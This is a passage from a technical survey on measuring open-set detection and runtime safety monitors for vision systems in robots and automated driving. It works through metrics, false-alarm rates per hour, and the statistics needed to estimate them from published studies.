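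Using a single threshold is fine if the system will use the same one. But few robots would act on a box with 5% confidence, and 80% recall doesn't suit every application. The conventions also vary. *OSAD* (2024), on finding aircraft in radar images, reports WI at a confidence of 0.5 and multiplies it by 100. *Beyond Known Objects* reports a WI of 4.88 and an A-OSE of 308 for its best method on COCO-Open. That WI is presumably a percentage too, since as a plain ratio it would mean nearly five open-set errors for every known-class detection.

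Hosoya and colleagues recommend measuring AP for unknown objects as well as known ones. They compared three open-set detectors with an ordinary detector that labelled a box "unknown" when a simple uncertainty score was high. The open-set detectors had done well on A-OSE and WI in earlier papers, but their AP for unknown objects was about the same as the ordinary detector's or worse.

To calculate AP, an evaluator has to know which objects the detector should have found. This is hard to define in an open world, where a car's wheel or headlight could also count as an object. Hosoya and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting unknowns to a familiar category. For example, a detector trained on one region's traffic signs has to find unfamiliar signs from another region. This makes AP measurable, but it leaves out objects such as a mattress on the road, which belongs to no category the developer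 thought of.

Like AUROC, AP averages over thresholds, so it has the same weakness. In Bhatti and colleagues' tests with CLIP, the distance-based score had a larger area under the precision-recall curve than the energy score (80.7% against 76.1%), but it wrongly rejected more known images when each score's threshold was set to catch 95% of unknowns.

For unknown objects, many researchers report only recall. According to *Open World Object Detection* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the field usually reports unknown recall and mAP for the known classes. *YOLO-UniOW* (2024) explains that recall is used because labelling every remaining object in a scene is impractical. A correct "unknown" box on an unlabelled object counts as a mistake, which makes precision and AP too low. Recall does not penalise such boxes, but a detector can raise its recall by putting "unknown" boxes everywhere.

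Montoya and colleagues show why several measures are useful together. They set a threshold on each uncertainty score to accept 95% of valid samples, then checked whether the flagged detections were on labelled unknown objects. They also grouped the unknowns by how much they resembled the known classes. Foxes and bears were "near" for a detector trained on dogs and cats, while the "farther" group contained everyday photographs for one trained on driving scenes.

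On average, the methods found about 14% of near unknowns. In the farther group, they found about 3% or 9%, depending on the type of method. But nOSE was best in the farther group because the detectors missed so many objects there. AUROC and FPR95 showed no clear trend between the groups.

### Removing the right answer

Objects can still be unknown to vision-language models, even though these models learn from huge numbers of captioned images, because they choose from a list of class names that the user supplies. The model places pictures and text in a common space and picks the name closest to the image. CLIP works this way, and so do "open-vocabulary" detectors, which label boxes instead of whole images.

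But the list is still finite. If it includes "cow" and "horse" but not "sheep", a sheep is an unknown object even if the model saw thousands of sheep in training. In *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models*, Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) tested how well these models reject such objects.

They tested every image twice:

1. With all the class names on the list. They kept the correct predictions and their uncertainty scores.
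2. With the names of all classes present in the image removed. Every prediction was then an open-set error, and they kept those scores too.

This avoids having to decide whether a wrong box is on an unlabelled object, but it depends on accurate labels. If the labels omit a dog in the background, "dog" stays on the list and a correct detection of the dog counts as an open-set error.

The classifier evaluation used 50,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. CLIP classified 31,023 correctly in the first test. In the second, it made 50,000 open-set errors, one per image, because it had no way to answer "none of these". The evaluation then measured how well the uncertainty scores separated the correct classifications from the open-set errors.

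Miller and colleagues treat correct predictions as positives, so precision is the share of accepted predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of correct predictions that are accepted. With softmax confidence as the score, CLIP had an AUROC of 79.7%. At 95% recall, its precision was 46.2%, so more than half of the accepted predictions were open-set errors. At 95% precision, its recall was only 3.4%.

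The other classifiers had similar problems. With the best score for each of the six, precision at 95% recall was between 46.2% and 58.4%, and recall at 95% precision was between 3.4% and 11.1%. SigLIP's recall may be below that range, because the paper reports it as 2.2% in two places and 5.2% in another. The seven detectors had precision of 5.9% to 21.9% at 95% recall, and recall of 16.3% to 48.5% at 95% precision.

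When the researchers added the names of related classes to the list, both accuracy and the separation of open-set errors got worse.

### What CLIP's precision depends on

Combining the counts with CLIP's precision gives its error rates. At 95% recall, CLIP accepts 29,472 correct predictions. If these are 46.2% of everything it accepts, it also accepts about 34,300 open-set errors. The same calculation works for the stricter threshold.

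| | At 95% recall | At 95% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 29,472 (95%) | 1,055 (3.4%) |
| Open-set errors accepted | about 34,300 | about 56 |
| OSR | 69% | 0.11% |

An OSR of 69% is poor however common unknown objects are, but the precision of 46.2% applies only to a test with equal numbers of known and unknown images.

Suppose a robot sees one unknown object for every 100 known ones, and CLIP has the same error rates as in the test. It labels 62 of the 100 correctly and accepts 59 of those, along with an average of 0.69 unknowns, so its precision is about 99%. If it accepted everything, precision would still be 62/63, or 98%. CLIP could therefore meet a 95% precision target without rejecting anything, and its recall at that precision would rise from 3.4% to 100%.

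These figures leave out the known images that CLIP misclassifies, 38% of the total. A robot would accept some of those too, so fewer than 99% of the labels it accepted would be right.

Even within the study, having more errors of one type can make that type look harder to reject. Miller and colleagues also tested how well CLIP's confidence separated its correct predictions from its 18,977 ordinary misclassifications. Precision at 95% recall was 68.5%, compared with 46.2% for open-set errors. But the same conversion shows that CLIP accepted 71% of the misclassifications at that threshold and 69% of the open-set errors. Open-set errors were slightly easier to reject, and precision was lower only because there were more of them.

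Miller and colleagues suspect that open-set errors are more often overconfident, because the difference is larger at strict thresholds. Recall at 95% precision was 30.0% against misclassifications and 3.4% against open-set errors. They may be right, but part of this gap must come from the larger number of errors, and the published figures don't show how much.

A developer can estimate precision for a new setting by putting the test's error rates and the new prevalence into the formula. This assumes that the new unknowns are about as hard to reject as the old ones, but they may not be. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, so a dog whose breed is removed from the list still resembles many of the remaining classes. A list of vehicles and road users might include nothing that resembles a fallen tree.

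### Two detectors and 1.6 million errors

Precision is more useful than rates for comparing detectors on the same images, because it reflects how many errors each detector makes. Miller and colleagues ran seven open-vocabulary detectors on 4,952 COCO images. Two of them, ViLD and VLDet, together made nearly 1.6 million open-set errors, most of them from ViLD. The accepted errors and OSR below follow from the published precision and counts.

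| | ViLD (softmax) | VLDet |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 97.0% | 92.8% |
| All open-set errors | 1,485,600 | 112,923 |
| OSR at 95% recall | 13% | 44% |
| Open-set errors accepted at 95% recall | about 188,000 | about 50,000 |
| Precision at 95% recall | 7.5% | 21.9% |
| Recall at 95% precision | 15.4% | 48.5% |

ViLD is clearly better than VLDet by AUROC and OSR. It rejects 87% of its open-set errors, while VLDet rejects 56%. But ViLD starts with 13 times as many errors, so after rejection it still has 38 per image, while VLDet has 10.

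Extra errors that are easy to reject improve AUROC and OSR, as the previous section showed. They don't raise precision at 95% recall, because only boxes above the threshold count toward it. Miller and colleagues prefer precision-recall curves to ROC curves for this reason.

The absolute values are less informative than the comparison. The researchers set no minimum confidence, so reaching 95% recall meant accepting correct boxes with very low scores, along with the many incorrect boxes that scored at least as high. A robot with an ordinary minimum confidence would discard many of these boxes and probably have higher precision, but it would also lose some correct detections.

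Recall can also mislead, because it is a share of the detector's own correct detections. VLDet correctly detected 14,751 of the 36,781 labelled objects in the images, so keeping 95% of its correct detections means finding 38% of the objects.

In one of the study's experiments, the researchers gave the models extra "negative" options, such as random words or random points in the text space, and rejected any prediction where the model chose one. With ImageBind, a classifier, 2,500 random words cut the open-set errors from 50,000 to 22,872 but lowered accuracy from 76.8% to 68.4%. With Detic, a detector, 100 random points removed every open-set error, and precision at 95% recall and recall at 95% precision were both 100%. But Detic made only 371 correct detections, down from 14,670, and its mAP fell from 39.1 to 0.7. The absolute counts make it clear that this detector is useless despite its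 two perfect scores.

### Tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated this two-pass test on newer models. Some experiments from 2025 and 2026 address parts of the question, but none gives the precision of accepted predictions against open-set errors.

*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) comes close to the second pass. The researchers tested chat models that accept images by removing the right answer from a multiple-choice question and offering "None of the above" instead. When the other options didn't include class names, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose "None of the above" for only 3.2% of bird images and 3.8% of dog images. InternVL 2.5-8B did so for 17.7% and 33.5%. These are rejection rates for unknowns, but they cover only one way of asking, and the test has no threshold that a developer could tighten. *When VLMs Meet Image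 Classification* (2025) also reports that such models often fail to answer "None" when no label fits.

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains OOD?*, compared 37 vision-language models released between 2021 and 2025. They gave each model its own threshold, set so that about 5% of ordinary background images would match any of 553 unusual concepts, and measured how often the model recognised the right concept in deliberately difficult images. The average was 48.4% for models from 2022, 41.1% for 2023, 51.4% for 2024 and 52.4% for 2025, so progress has been slow by this measure. The study tested whether a model recognises a concept when asked for it, whereas Miller and colleagues tested what happens when the right name is missing.

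In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked ten current models yes-or-no questions about objects that were inconspicuous or looked unusual. The models did noticeably worse than on ordinary images, even though the objects belonged to common classes. These are hard examples of known classes, so we can infer little from the result about how well the models reject unknown ones.

*Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?* (2026) reports precision, but over all kinds of wrong boxes. OWLv2 made 21,408 correct detections and 47,058 wrong ones. The paper reports this as a "69% false positive rate", which is one minus precision. That figure would rise if the aircraft flew over emptier land, even if the detector found the same share of objects and made the same number of mistakes per image.

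## False alarms per hour, and the test data needed to measure them

Papers usually report false-alarm rates per image or per detection, but a driver or fleet operator wants to know how many false alarms to expect in an hour. A camera that takes ten frames a second takes 36,000 an hour. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of them flags 360 an hour. To wrongly flag only one an hour, it would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.003%. A monitor that checks each object separately needs an even lower rate. With 20 objects in view, it makes 720,000 decisions an hour, so one false alarm an hour is a rate of about 1.4 in a million.

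In this section, a false alarm means that a monitor raised an alarm when nothing was wrong or, in the aircraft studies, that the detector reported an aircraft that wasn't there.

### From flagged frames to alarms

Two frames taken a tenth of a second apart look almost the same, so a monitor that makes an error in one frame will probably repeat it in the next. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a test of collision monitors. When the car stood still, the driving software sometimes detected the car itself as another vehicle. In one scene this happened from frame 16 to frame 34, which is about nine seconds at two frames a second. Across the test, a simple overlap rule gave 22 safe frames a non-zero collision score because of this mistake. Counting by frame could give 22 false alarms, but a driver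 would notice far fewer.

The rate per frame doesn't determine the number of alarms. The 360 flagged frames could be 360 separate flickers, 18 alarms of two seconds each, or one alarm of 36 seconds. To count alarms, evaluators group flagged frames into events, usually unbroken runs. The number of events per hour is then the number of flagged frames per hour divided by the average run length in frames.

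A looser threshold can lower the count of false-alarm events by merging neighbouring alarms. A monitor that stayed in alarm for a whole trip would add only one event to the count. A report that gives an event count therefore also needs to give the share of driving time that the monitor spends in alarm.

Grouping also changes how we count misses, since a system doesn't have to detect a hazard in every frame. *AirTrack* (2022), on detecting other aircraft with an airborne camera, reports that two versions of its system had a recall of 48% and 46% but detected 95% and 96% of encounters. An encounter counted as detected if the system tracked the other aircraft steadily for at least three seconds before it came within 2,000 feet. The two versions made 0.0111 and 0.0018 false detections per image, which at ten images a second would be about 400 and 65 an hour.

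Unlike studies that group frames, *A Dataset of Stationary, Fixed-wing Aircraft on a Collision Course* (2021) counts each frame above the threshold as a false alarm. On a camera with 15 frames a second, a two-second mistake would count as 30 false alarms.

### Waiting for several frames in a row

The simplest way to remove short false alarms is to raise an alarm only after the monitor has flagged several frames in a row. If frames were independent and 1% of them were flagged, the chance of three flags in a row would be one in a million, or about one false alarm every 28 hours at 10 frames per second.

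Now suppose that after each wrongly flagged frame, there is a 90% chance that the monitor wrongly flags the next one too. The 360 flagged frames then form about 36 runs with an average length of ten, and 81% of the runs last at least three frames. Requiring three flagged frames in a row leaves 29 false alarms an hour, about 800 times as many as if errors were independent between frames. Reducing this to one an hour requires 35 flagged frames in a row, which takes 3.5 seconds. A car at 20 m/s travels 70 metres in that time.

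Waiting for a long run of consecutive flags can also cause a monitor to miss real hazards. If a monitor flagged each frame of a real hazard with a probability of 95%, independently of the others, it would flag every frame in only about one in six stretches of 35 frames. A looser rule, such as requiring 28 flags in the last 35 frames, allows some gaps.

James, Ford and Molloy (2019), in *Below Horizon Aircraft Detection Using Deep Learning for Vision-Based Sense and Avoid*, measured the trade-off with a camera on a light aircraft. A neural network labelled each pixel as aircraft or background, and the system reported an aircraft when the network had found one in nearly the same place for a set number of consecutive frames. In ten head-on encounters, requiring 16 consecutive frames gave 48 false alarms an hour, and requiring 31 gave none.

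At the camera's 15 frames a second, the longer window adds a one-second delay. With it, the system detected the other aircraft at an average distance of 1,560 metres. If the two aircraft were closing at 100 m/s, the extra second would reduce the warning distance by about 100 metres, which seems worthwhile to remove 48 false alarms an hour.

But James and colleagues chose 31 frames because it was the shortest window with no false alarms on those same ten encounters, so another ten might well produce some. Choosing a setting this way is common in the field. *Quickest Detection of Intermittent Signals With Application to Vision Based Aircraft Detection* (2018) also reports distances at the lowest threshold that gave no false alarms on its test recordings.

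The waiting rule also made the system miss a real aircraft. In one recording, an aircraft that the pilots hadn't noticed crossed the view, but the network recognised it only now and then, so the system never reported it. The network ran at two frames a second on the researchers' computer, so a window of 31 frames would take more than 15 seconds. The researchers expected a specialised implementation to be faster.

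Another kind of filter uses two thresholds, so that a score hovering near one of them doesn't keep switching the alarm on and off. *LSRE* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of filter in a monitor for situations such as a stopped school bus or an approaching ambulance. The alarm starts when a safety score falls to the lower threshold and stays on until the score rises to the upper one.

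The monitor ran during 30 minutes of ordinary driving in the CARLA simulator. None of the situations it is meant to detect occurred, so every flagged frame was a false alarm. The monitor flagged 8.29% of frames without the filter and 0.98% with it.

A false-alarm rate of 0.98% still amounts to 35 seconds of false alarm per hour, compared with almost five minutes without the filter. At the monitor's usual ten frames a second, that is about 350 falsely flagged frames an hour, down from nearly 3,000. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the filter removes nearly all false triggers and makes the signal stable enough for practical use. However, their test counted frames, not separate alarms, so the 35 seconds could be one long alarm or dozens of short ones. Even if each alarm lasted ten seconds, there would be three or four an hour.

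The filter may also delay real warnings, because the score has to fall further before the alarm starts. In staged hazards, the monitor warned an average of 2.5 seconds before the hazard began. The experiments don't compare warning times with and without the filter, so the size of any delay is unknown.

### A collision monitor on 50 minutes of driving

Xiong and colleagues did count alarms, and compared monitors at the same number of false alarms per minute. Their monitors check end-to-end planners, which are neural networks that turn sensor data into a planned path for the car. The best monitor, RiskMonitor-G, estimates the probability of a collision in the next three seconds from the planner's internal activations and the predicted positions of other road users relative to the planned path. The overlap rule mentioned above is a simpler monitor that checks whether the planned path overlaps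 with the predicted path of any other road user.

The test used the same nuScenes scenes as TRIM, and the planners did not steer the car. A plan counted as a collision if it would have brought the car within one metre of another road user's recorded position, so some "collisions" were near misses. By this definition, 7% to 8% of frames contained a collision.

Because each plan covers three seconds, one hazard usually affects several frames in a row. Xiong and colleagues treated each run of such frames as one collision episode, and each run of flagged frames as one alarm. An alarm was false if no collision frame occurred during it or in the following three seconds. An episode counted as detected if an alarm was active at any time from three seconds before the episode started until it ended.

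They then set thresholds that gave 0.5, 1 and 2 false alarms a minute. The table shows the share of collision episodes that RiskMonitor-G detected for each of four planners, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Planner | One false alarm every 2 minutes | One every minute | One every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 52.7% (40.6–65.1) | 68.8% (58.3–79.5) | 83.9% (75.0–92.0) |
| VAD | 33.6% (24.3–43.4) | 45.5% (35.7–55.2) | 70.9% (63.7–78.6) |
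| GenAD | 47.8% (37.9–58.0) | 68.7% (58.7–78.0) | 77.4% (68.2–85.1) |
| SparseDrive | 54.0% (42.5–64.5) | 58.4% (47.7–68.8) | 73.4% (64.1–82.5) |

At one false alarm every two minutes, the monitor detected 34% to 54% of the collision episodes. It detected 71% to 84% at one false alarm every 30 seconds. The planners entered a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, so at that setting false alarms were about as common as collision episodes.

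Even at the strictest setting, the monitor raises 30 false alarms an hour. Xiong and colleagues give one an hour as an example of a rate relevant to real use, but state that 50 minutes of driving is too little to measure it. At that rate, the test would contain an average of 0.83 false alarms. They therefore don't claim the monitor is ready for use on the road.

The false-alarm rate at the strictest setting is uncertain because it is based on 25 false alarms. If those arrived independently, the true rate could be from about 0.3 to 0.7 a minute. The confidence intervals in the table don't include this uncertainty, because Xiong and colleagues set each threshold on the full set of scenes and kept it fixed when they calculated the intervals. A developer who used the same threshold in another city could get noticeably more or fewer false alarms.

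### What a test without false alarms proves

Suppose a monitor has a probability p of raising a false alarm in each of n independent trials. The chance that it raises none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes 30,000 trials without a false alarm. The same rule works for time. If a monitor raises no false alarms in T hours, and alarms arrive independently at a constant rate, the upper limit on the rate is 3/T false alarms per hour. A single false alarm during the test raises the limit to about 4.7/T.

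| Rate to rule out | Driving needed with no false alarms | With one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One an hour | 3 hours | 4.7 hours |
| One in 10 hours | 30 hours | 47 hours |
| One in 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours | 4,700 hours |

A monitor that raised no false alarms in the 50 minutes of nuScenes driving would have an upper limit of 3.6 per hour on its false-alarm rate. Three thousand hours is 125 days of nonstop driving, and the developer would have to start again after any change to the monitor that might affect its alarms.

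The rule helps to interpret published results of zero false alarms. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tested monitors on a small wheeled robot that followed a track marked with tape. The paper's own monitors compare the robot's steering for a camera image with its steering for an altered copy. For example, mirroring the image should reverse the steering angle. All but one of the monitors tested raised no false alarms in 30 normal laps of the first circuit.

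With no false alarms in 30 laps, the 3/n rule means that up to 10% of laps could still produce one. Each lap took about 36 seconds, so the test lasted about 18 minutes and the upper limit is about ten false alarms an hour. The mirroring monitor, for example, had no false alarms on the first circuit, where the researchers had also set its threshold, but raised three on the second.

In *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021) used a laser scan to check the object positions reported by a perception system. In simulation, this check produced no false alarms until the random error in these positions exceeded about 0.3 metres. Each test scenario had more than 1,000 object states, each a single object at a single moment, which they considered enough for statistical significance.

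A thousand trials without a false alarm put an upper limit of 0.3% on the false-alarm rate. A car that checks 30 objects ten times a second makes just over a million checks an hour, so a rate of 0.3% would mean more than 3,000 false alarms an hour. The real rate may be far lower, but a thousand trials are too few to show it. A second check, on whether each object moves plausibly, had a false-alarm rate below 0.5%. Buerkle and colleagues call this negligibly low, but at the same number of checks per hour, a rate of 0.5% would mean 5,400 false alarms an hour.

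### When the test does contain errors

A rate based on a few errors is also imprecise. If a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 independent trials, its measured error rate is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.7% to 6.5%. If it makes five errors in 500 trials, the measured rate is 1%, with an interval of about 0.3% to 2.3%, so the true rate could be less than a third of the estimate or more than twice as high.

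The same applies to the fixed OSRs that Miller and colleagues use. With 500 open-set errors in the test, a threshold at 1% OSR depends on only five of them, and a different five could change the threshold substantially.

When errors are rare, the relative precision of a measured error rate depends almost entirely on the number of errors observed. The standard error is roughly the rate divided by the square root of that number. Measuring a false-alarm rate to within about 20%, with 95% confidence, therefore takes around 100 false alarms. If they occur once an hour, that means 100 hours of driving. Showing only that the rate is below one an hour, with the same confidence, would take three hours without a false alarm.

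Comparing two monitors can also take a long time. If one raises one false alarm an hour and the other raises two, a developer who tests them on separate drives needs about 24 hours of driving for each to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Running both on the same recordings may reduce the time needed, because difficult stretches of road then affect both.

### Counting scenes instead of frames

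All these calculations assume independent trials, but neighbouring frames are not independent. At ten frames a second, a car collects 30,000 frames in 50 minutes. If it spends those minutes on one empty road, those frames test the monitor on little more than one situation.

A rough formula shows the effect. If each scene has m frames and the errors of two frames in the same scene have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the measured rate is larger than for independent frames by a factor of:

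1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The nuScenes test set has 6,019 frames in 150 scenes, or about 40 per scene. If frames from the same scene had a correlation of 0.2 (an invented value), the 6,019 frames would carry about as much information as 680 independent ones, a reduction by a factor of 8.8. The correct confidence interval would then be about three times as wide as one calculated as if the frames were independent.

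Xiong and colleagues avoid having to estimate the correlation by resampling whole scenes, a form of the statistical method called the bootstrap:

1. Draw 150 scenes at random from the 150 in the test, allowing the same scene to come up more than once.
2. Keep all the frames of each drawn scene and calculate the measure again.
3. Repeat this 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

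To compare two monitors, they calculate the difference between them on each resample. They call it significant only if the 95% interval excludes zero.

Their second test shows how much the choice of unit matters. It ran the planner UniAD in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that creates dangerous situations from recorded scenes. This produced 28,025 frames, about six times the 4,650 nuScenes frames they could score for the same planner, but the simulated frames came from only 14 scenes. RiskMonitor-G's AUROC in the simulator was 7.4 points higher than the overlap rule's, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.4, so the difference was not significant. On nuScenes the difference was 11.7 points, with a narrower interval of 8.3 to 15.1.

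Resampling fails when a test has no false alarms, because every resample then has none either. The interval runs from zero to zero, which would mean that the monitor never raises a false alarm. The 3/n rule still works if n is the number of scenes. For 150 scenes without a false alarm, the upper limit is a false alarm in 2% of scenes. An hour contains 180 scenes of 20 seconds, so the limit is again 3.6 false alarms an hour.

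Scenes can also resemble one another. If a developer records 150 scenes in one city in one dry week, resampling them won't show how the system performs in snow.

### Different AUROC, same result

Two monitors in the nuScenes study also have clearly different AUROCs but are hard to tell apart at a low false-alarm rate. The table shows RiskMonitor-G's result minus the overlap rule's, in percentage points.

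| Planner | Difference in AUROC | Difference in episodes detected at one false alarm a minute |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 11.7 (8.3 to 15.1) | 1.1 (−9.8 to 12.7) |
| VAD | 19.1 (14.4 to 24.0) | 0.0 (−8.9 to 9.1) |
| GenAD | 13.4 (9.0 to 18.5) | 8.7 (0.0 to 19.0) |
| SparseDrive | 13.0 (8.2 to 17.8) | −8.0 (−18.8 to 3.0) |

Part of the explanation is where each monitor makes its mistakes. The overlap rule gives a score above zero only when it predicts an overlap, and those frames include 45% to 61% of the collision frames. Within this group the rule is quite precise. Every other frame scores zero, so the rule can't rank the remaining collision frames above frames without a collision. This lowers its AUROC a great deal but matters little at a strict threshold, where the rule flags only frames with high scores.

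The other part of the explanation is sample size. AUROC uses all the frames, while the last column depends on between 67 and 115 collision episodes per planner and about 50 false alarms. For VAD, the estimated difference is zero, but the interval extends about nine points in either monitor's favor, so the test doesn't show that the monitors are equally good at this rate. At one false alarm every 30 seconds, where the rule has run out of non-zero scores, RiskMonitor-G was significantly better on three of the four planners.

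Identical scores also leave a monitor with fewer useful settings. Suppose a test has ten dangerous frames and 990 safe ones, and a monitor gives a score of 1 to five frames of each kind and 0 to the rest. Its only useful settings are to flag every frame or to flag just the ten that scored 1. The second setting catches half of the dangerous frames and flags 0.5% of the safe ones.

If the evaluation software sorts frames by score and happens to put dangerous frames ahead of others with the same score, it will report that the monitor catches 100% at the same false-alarm rate. Xiong and colleagues prevent this by putting tied frames in random order and averaging the event results over 200 orders. This is fair, but it describes a monitor that chooses at random which tied frames to flag, which no fixed threshold in a car could do.

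### What simulation can add

A simulator can run for thousands of hours and stage hazards that would be too dangerous to create on a public road. When Xiong and colleagues let RiskMonitor-G stop the car in NeuroNCAP whenever its risk score reached a threshold, the collision rate fell from 63.9% to 23.7%.

The same thresholds would be impractical on an ordinary road, because they flagged between 6% and 20% of the safe moments in the recordings used to set them. At two decisions a second, 6% is more than 400 false flags an hour. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that NeuroNCAP can't measure the effect on normal driving, because all of its scenarios are dangerous. Measuring false alarms would take long, mostly uneventful simulated drives.

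Simulation can also save time by concentrating on conditions that cause false alarms. Suppose fog makes up 1% of driving, and a monitor raises two false alarms an hour in fog but only one every 100 hours in clear weather. Overall, it raises about 0.03 an hour, so a car would need about 3,300 hours of normal driving to collect 100 false alarms. A simulator could produce about 200 in 100 hours of fog. To get the overall rate, the developer would then multiply the rate in fog by 1% and the rate in clear weather by 99%, and add the two.

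In this example, clear weather still accounts for a third of all false alarms, but 100 simulated hours of it would produce only about one false alarm. The calculation also depends on an accurate figure for how common fog is, and it can't include causes of false alarms that the developer hasn't thought of.

A bigger assumption is that the monitor responds to simulated images as it would to real ones. Ayerdi and colleagues used a physical robot partly to avoid this assumption. Buerkle and colleagues repeated part of their work with real laser scans from nuScenes and found that the monitor detected position errors about as well as in simulation, which supports using simulation to test error detection. But their false-alarm test added bell-shaped random noise to the true positions of simulated objects. Such noise very rarely produces very large errors, which may be more common in a real perception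 system.

### Extrapolating from the highest scores

When a test is too short to contain rare false alarms, a developer can estimate their rate by measuring how quickly the share of safe frames falls as the score threshold rises, then extending the trend. Suppose a high score means danger, and 1% of safe frames score above 0.7 and 0.1% above 0.8. If the share keeps falling tenfold with every 0.1, then 0.01% will score above 0.9, even if the test contains no such frame.

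Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other rare extremes, gives some justification for this. For many kinds of data, the part of the distribution above a high level u is close to a generalised Pareto distribution:

share of scores above u + y ≈ (share above u) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

σ sets the scale, and ξ sets how slowly the tail thins out. As ξ approaches zero, the last factor becomes e^(−y/σ), the steady decline in the example above. A positive ξ makes very high scores more common.

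A small error in ξ can cause a large error in the predicted false-alarm rate. Suppose 1% of safe frames score above u, σ is 1, and a developer assumes that ξ is zero. At ten frames a second, the threshold has to be 5.9 above u to flag one safe frame an hour. If ξ is really 0.2, the same threshold flags about seven. The test data may not reveal the mistake. At 2.3 above u, where the developer still has some data, 0.10% of safe frames would score higher if ξ were zero, and 0.15% if it were 0.2. In a test with 10,000 independent safe frames, that is about 10 frames or 15, which is too small a difference to show which value is right.

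The formula gives a rate per frame, so the developer still has to work out how flagged frames cluster into alarms. The developer could instead fit the curve to the highest score in each scene, but this leaves far fewer data points. The method also does badly with scores that have many ties, such as those of the overlap rule.

The monitor SelfOracle fits a probability distribution to its scores from normal driving and uses it to choose a threshold for an acceptable false-alarm rate. Ayerdi and colleagues later examined their own monitors and the ones they compared them with, and found that some had scores that didn't fit any known distribution. This makes a distribution fitted to all the scores hard to trust, but it doesn't rule out extreme value methods, which describe only the highest scores.

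They set the threshold 10% above the highest score from seven normal laps instead. Without the extra 10%, an eighth lap under the same conditions would have a one in eight chance of scoring higher than all seven and causing a false alarm. (The conformal thresholds in the next section use similar reasoning.) How much the extra 10% helps depends on how quickly scores become rarer above the seven-lap maximum, and seven laps provide almost no information about that.

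## Comparing uncertainty methods fairly

Ayerdi and colleagues set their monitor's threshold using only normal laps. Any developer has to do something similar, because the unknown objects a system will meet on the road aren't available in advance. Evaluators who compare uncertainty scores often skip this step and read error rates off ROC curves calculated from the test data, which can mean a different threshold for every set of unknowns. Their results also depend on what the test images contain and on what they count as a failure.

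In this section, a high score means that an input looks unfamiliar, so the system rejects inputs that score above the threshold.

### One threshold for every kind of unknown

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, keeping each one's threshold fixed. One used ODIN and the other used SNGP, which replaces a network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain far from its training data. The unfamiliar images came from tinyImageNet (small photographs of everyday things), LSUN (rooms and other scenes) and SVHN (house numbers). Each classifier's threshold flagged 5% of valid images.

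| | tinyImageNet | LSUN | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN, AUROC | 99.1% | 97.9% | 89.9% |
| ODIN, unknowns missed | 4.3% | 11.4% | 50.9% |
| SNGP, AUROC | 97.4% | 99.1% | 99.1% |
| SNGP, unknowns missed | 14.1% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

ODIN misses less than a third as many unknowns as SNGP on tinyImageNet but ten times as many on SVHN. A developer who tested on only one of these datasets could have good figures to support either method, depending on the dataset.

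ODIN's result on SVHN looks much better with the threshold reset to the point where its two error rates are equal, at 18.5%. But a developer could choose that threshold only by knowing in advance that the classifier would be shown SVHN's house numbers, and the classifier would then flag 18.5% of ordinary images.

A developer can also set the threshold on a separate collection of unknowns. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues used CIFAR-100, whose images look much like those in CIFAR-10, and chose the threshold at which the share of unknowns missed equaled the share of valid images flagged. ODIN then missed 0.5%, 1.9% and 17.0% of the unknowns in the three test sets, and SNGP missed 3.2%, 0.9% and 0.8%. However, ODIN also flagged 19.6% of valid images, and SNGP flagged 16.2%. Unknowns that are hard to tell from valid images lead to a strict threshold, so the choice of validation set partly determines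 the balance between missed unknowns and false alarms.

The Outlier Exposure FPR95 and the acceptance rate at 5% OSR both use a threshold set on the test unknowns. Both describe the low-error end of a curve well, but a developer also needs to know what OSR a threshold produces on unknowns that were not used to set it.

### A measure of the gap between scores

Two detectors can both separate valid inputs from unknowns perfectly, giving each an AUROC of 1, and still differ in how easy it is to set a threshold. If all valid inputs score below 0.1 and all unknowns above 0.9, almost any threshold works. If valid inputs score up to 0.49 and unknowns start at 0.51, a slightly misplaced threshold can misclassify many inputs.

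Humblot-Renaux and colleagues proposed AUTC, the area under the threshold curve, to reward a wide gap. It requires scores between 0 and 1. The evaluator plots the false rejection rate and the share of missed unknowns against the threshold, then averages the areas under the two curves. Lower is better. The area under the false rejection curve equals the mean score of the valid inputs, and the area under the other curve equals one minus the mean score of the unknowns. It follows that:

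AUTC = ½ × (1 − (mean score of unknowns − mean score of valid inputs))

AUTC depends only on the distance between the average score for valid images and the average score for unknowns. On tinyImageNet, ODIN's averages are 0.45 for valid images and 0.78 for unknowns, which gives an AUTC of 0.34. SNGP's are 0.03 and 0.50, which gives an AUTC of 0.26. Lower is better, so SNGP ranks above ODIN on AUTC, although ODIN has the higher AUROC and misses far fewer unknowns at the 5% threshold.

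Rescaling the scores changes AUTC without changing the detector. Suppose every valid input scores 0.4 and every unknown 0.6, so AUTC is 0.4. If a developer stretches the scale so that 0.4 becomes 0.1 and 0.6 becomes 0.9, AUTC falls to 0.1, even though the system can make the same decisions as before. Stretching doesn't help if the developer sets the threshold by the rank of valid scores, as in the next method, because the threshold moves with the scores.

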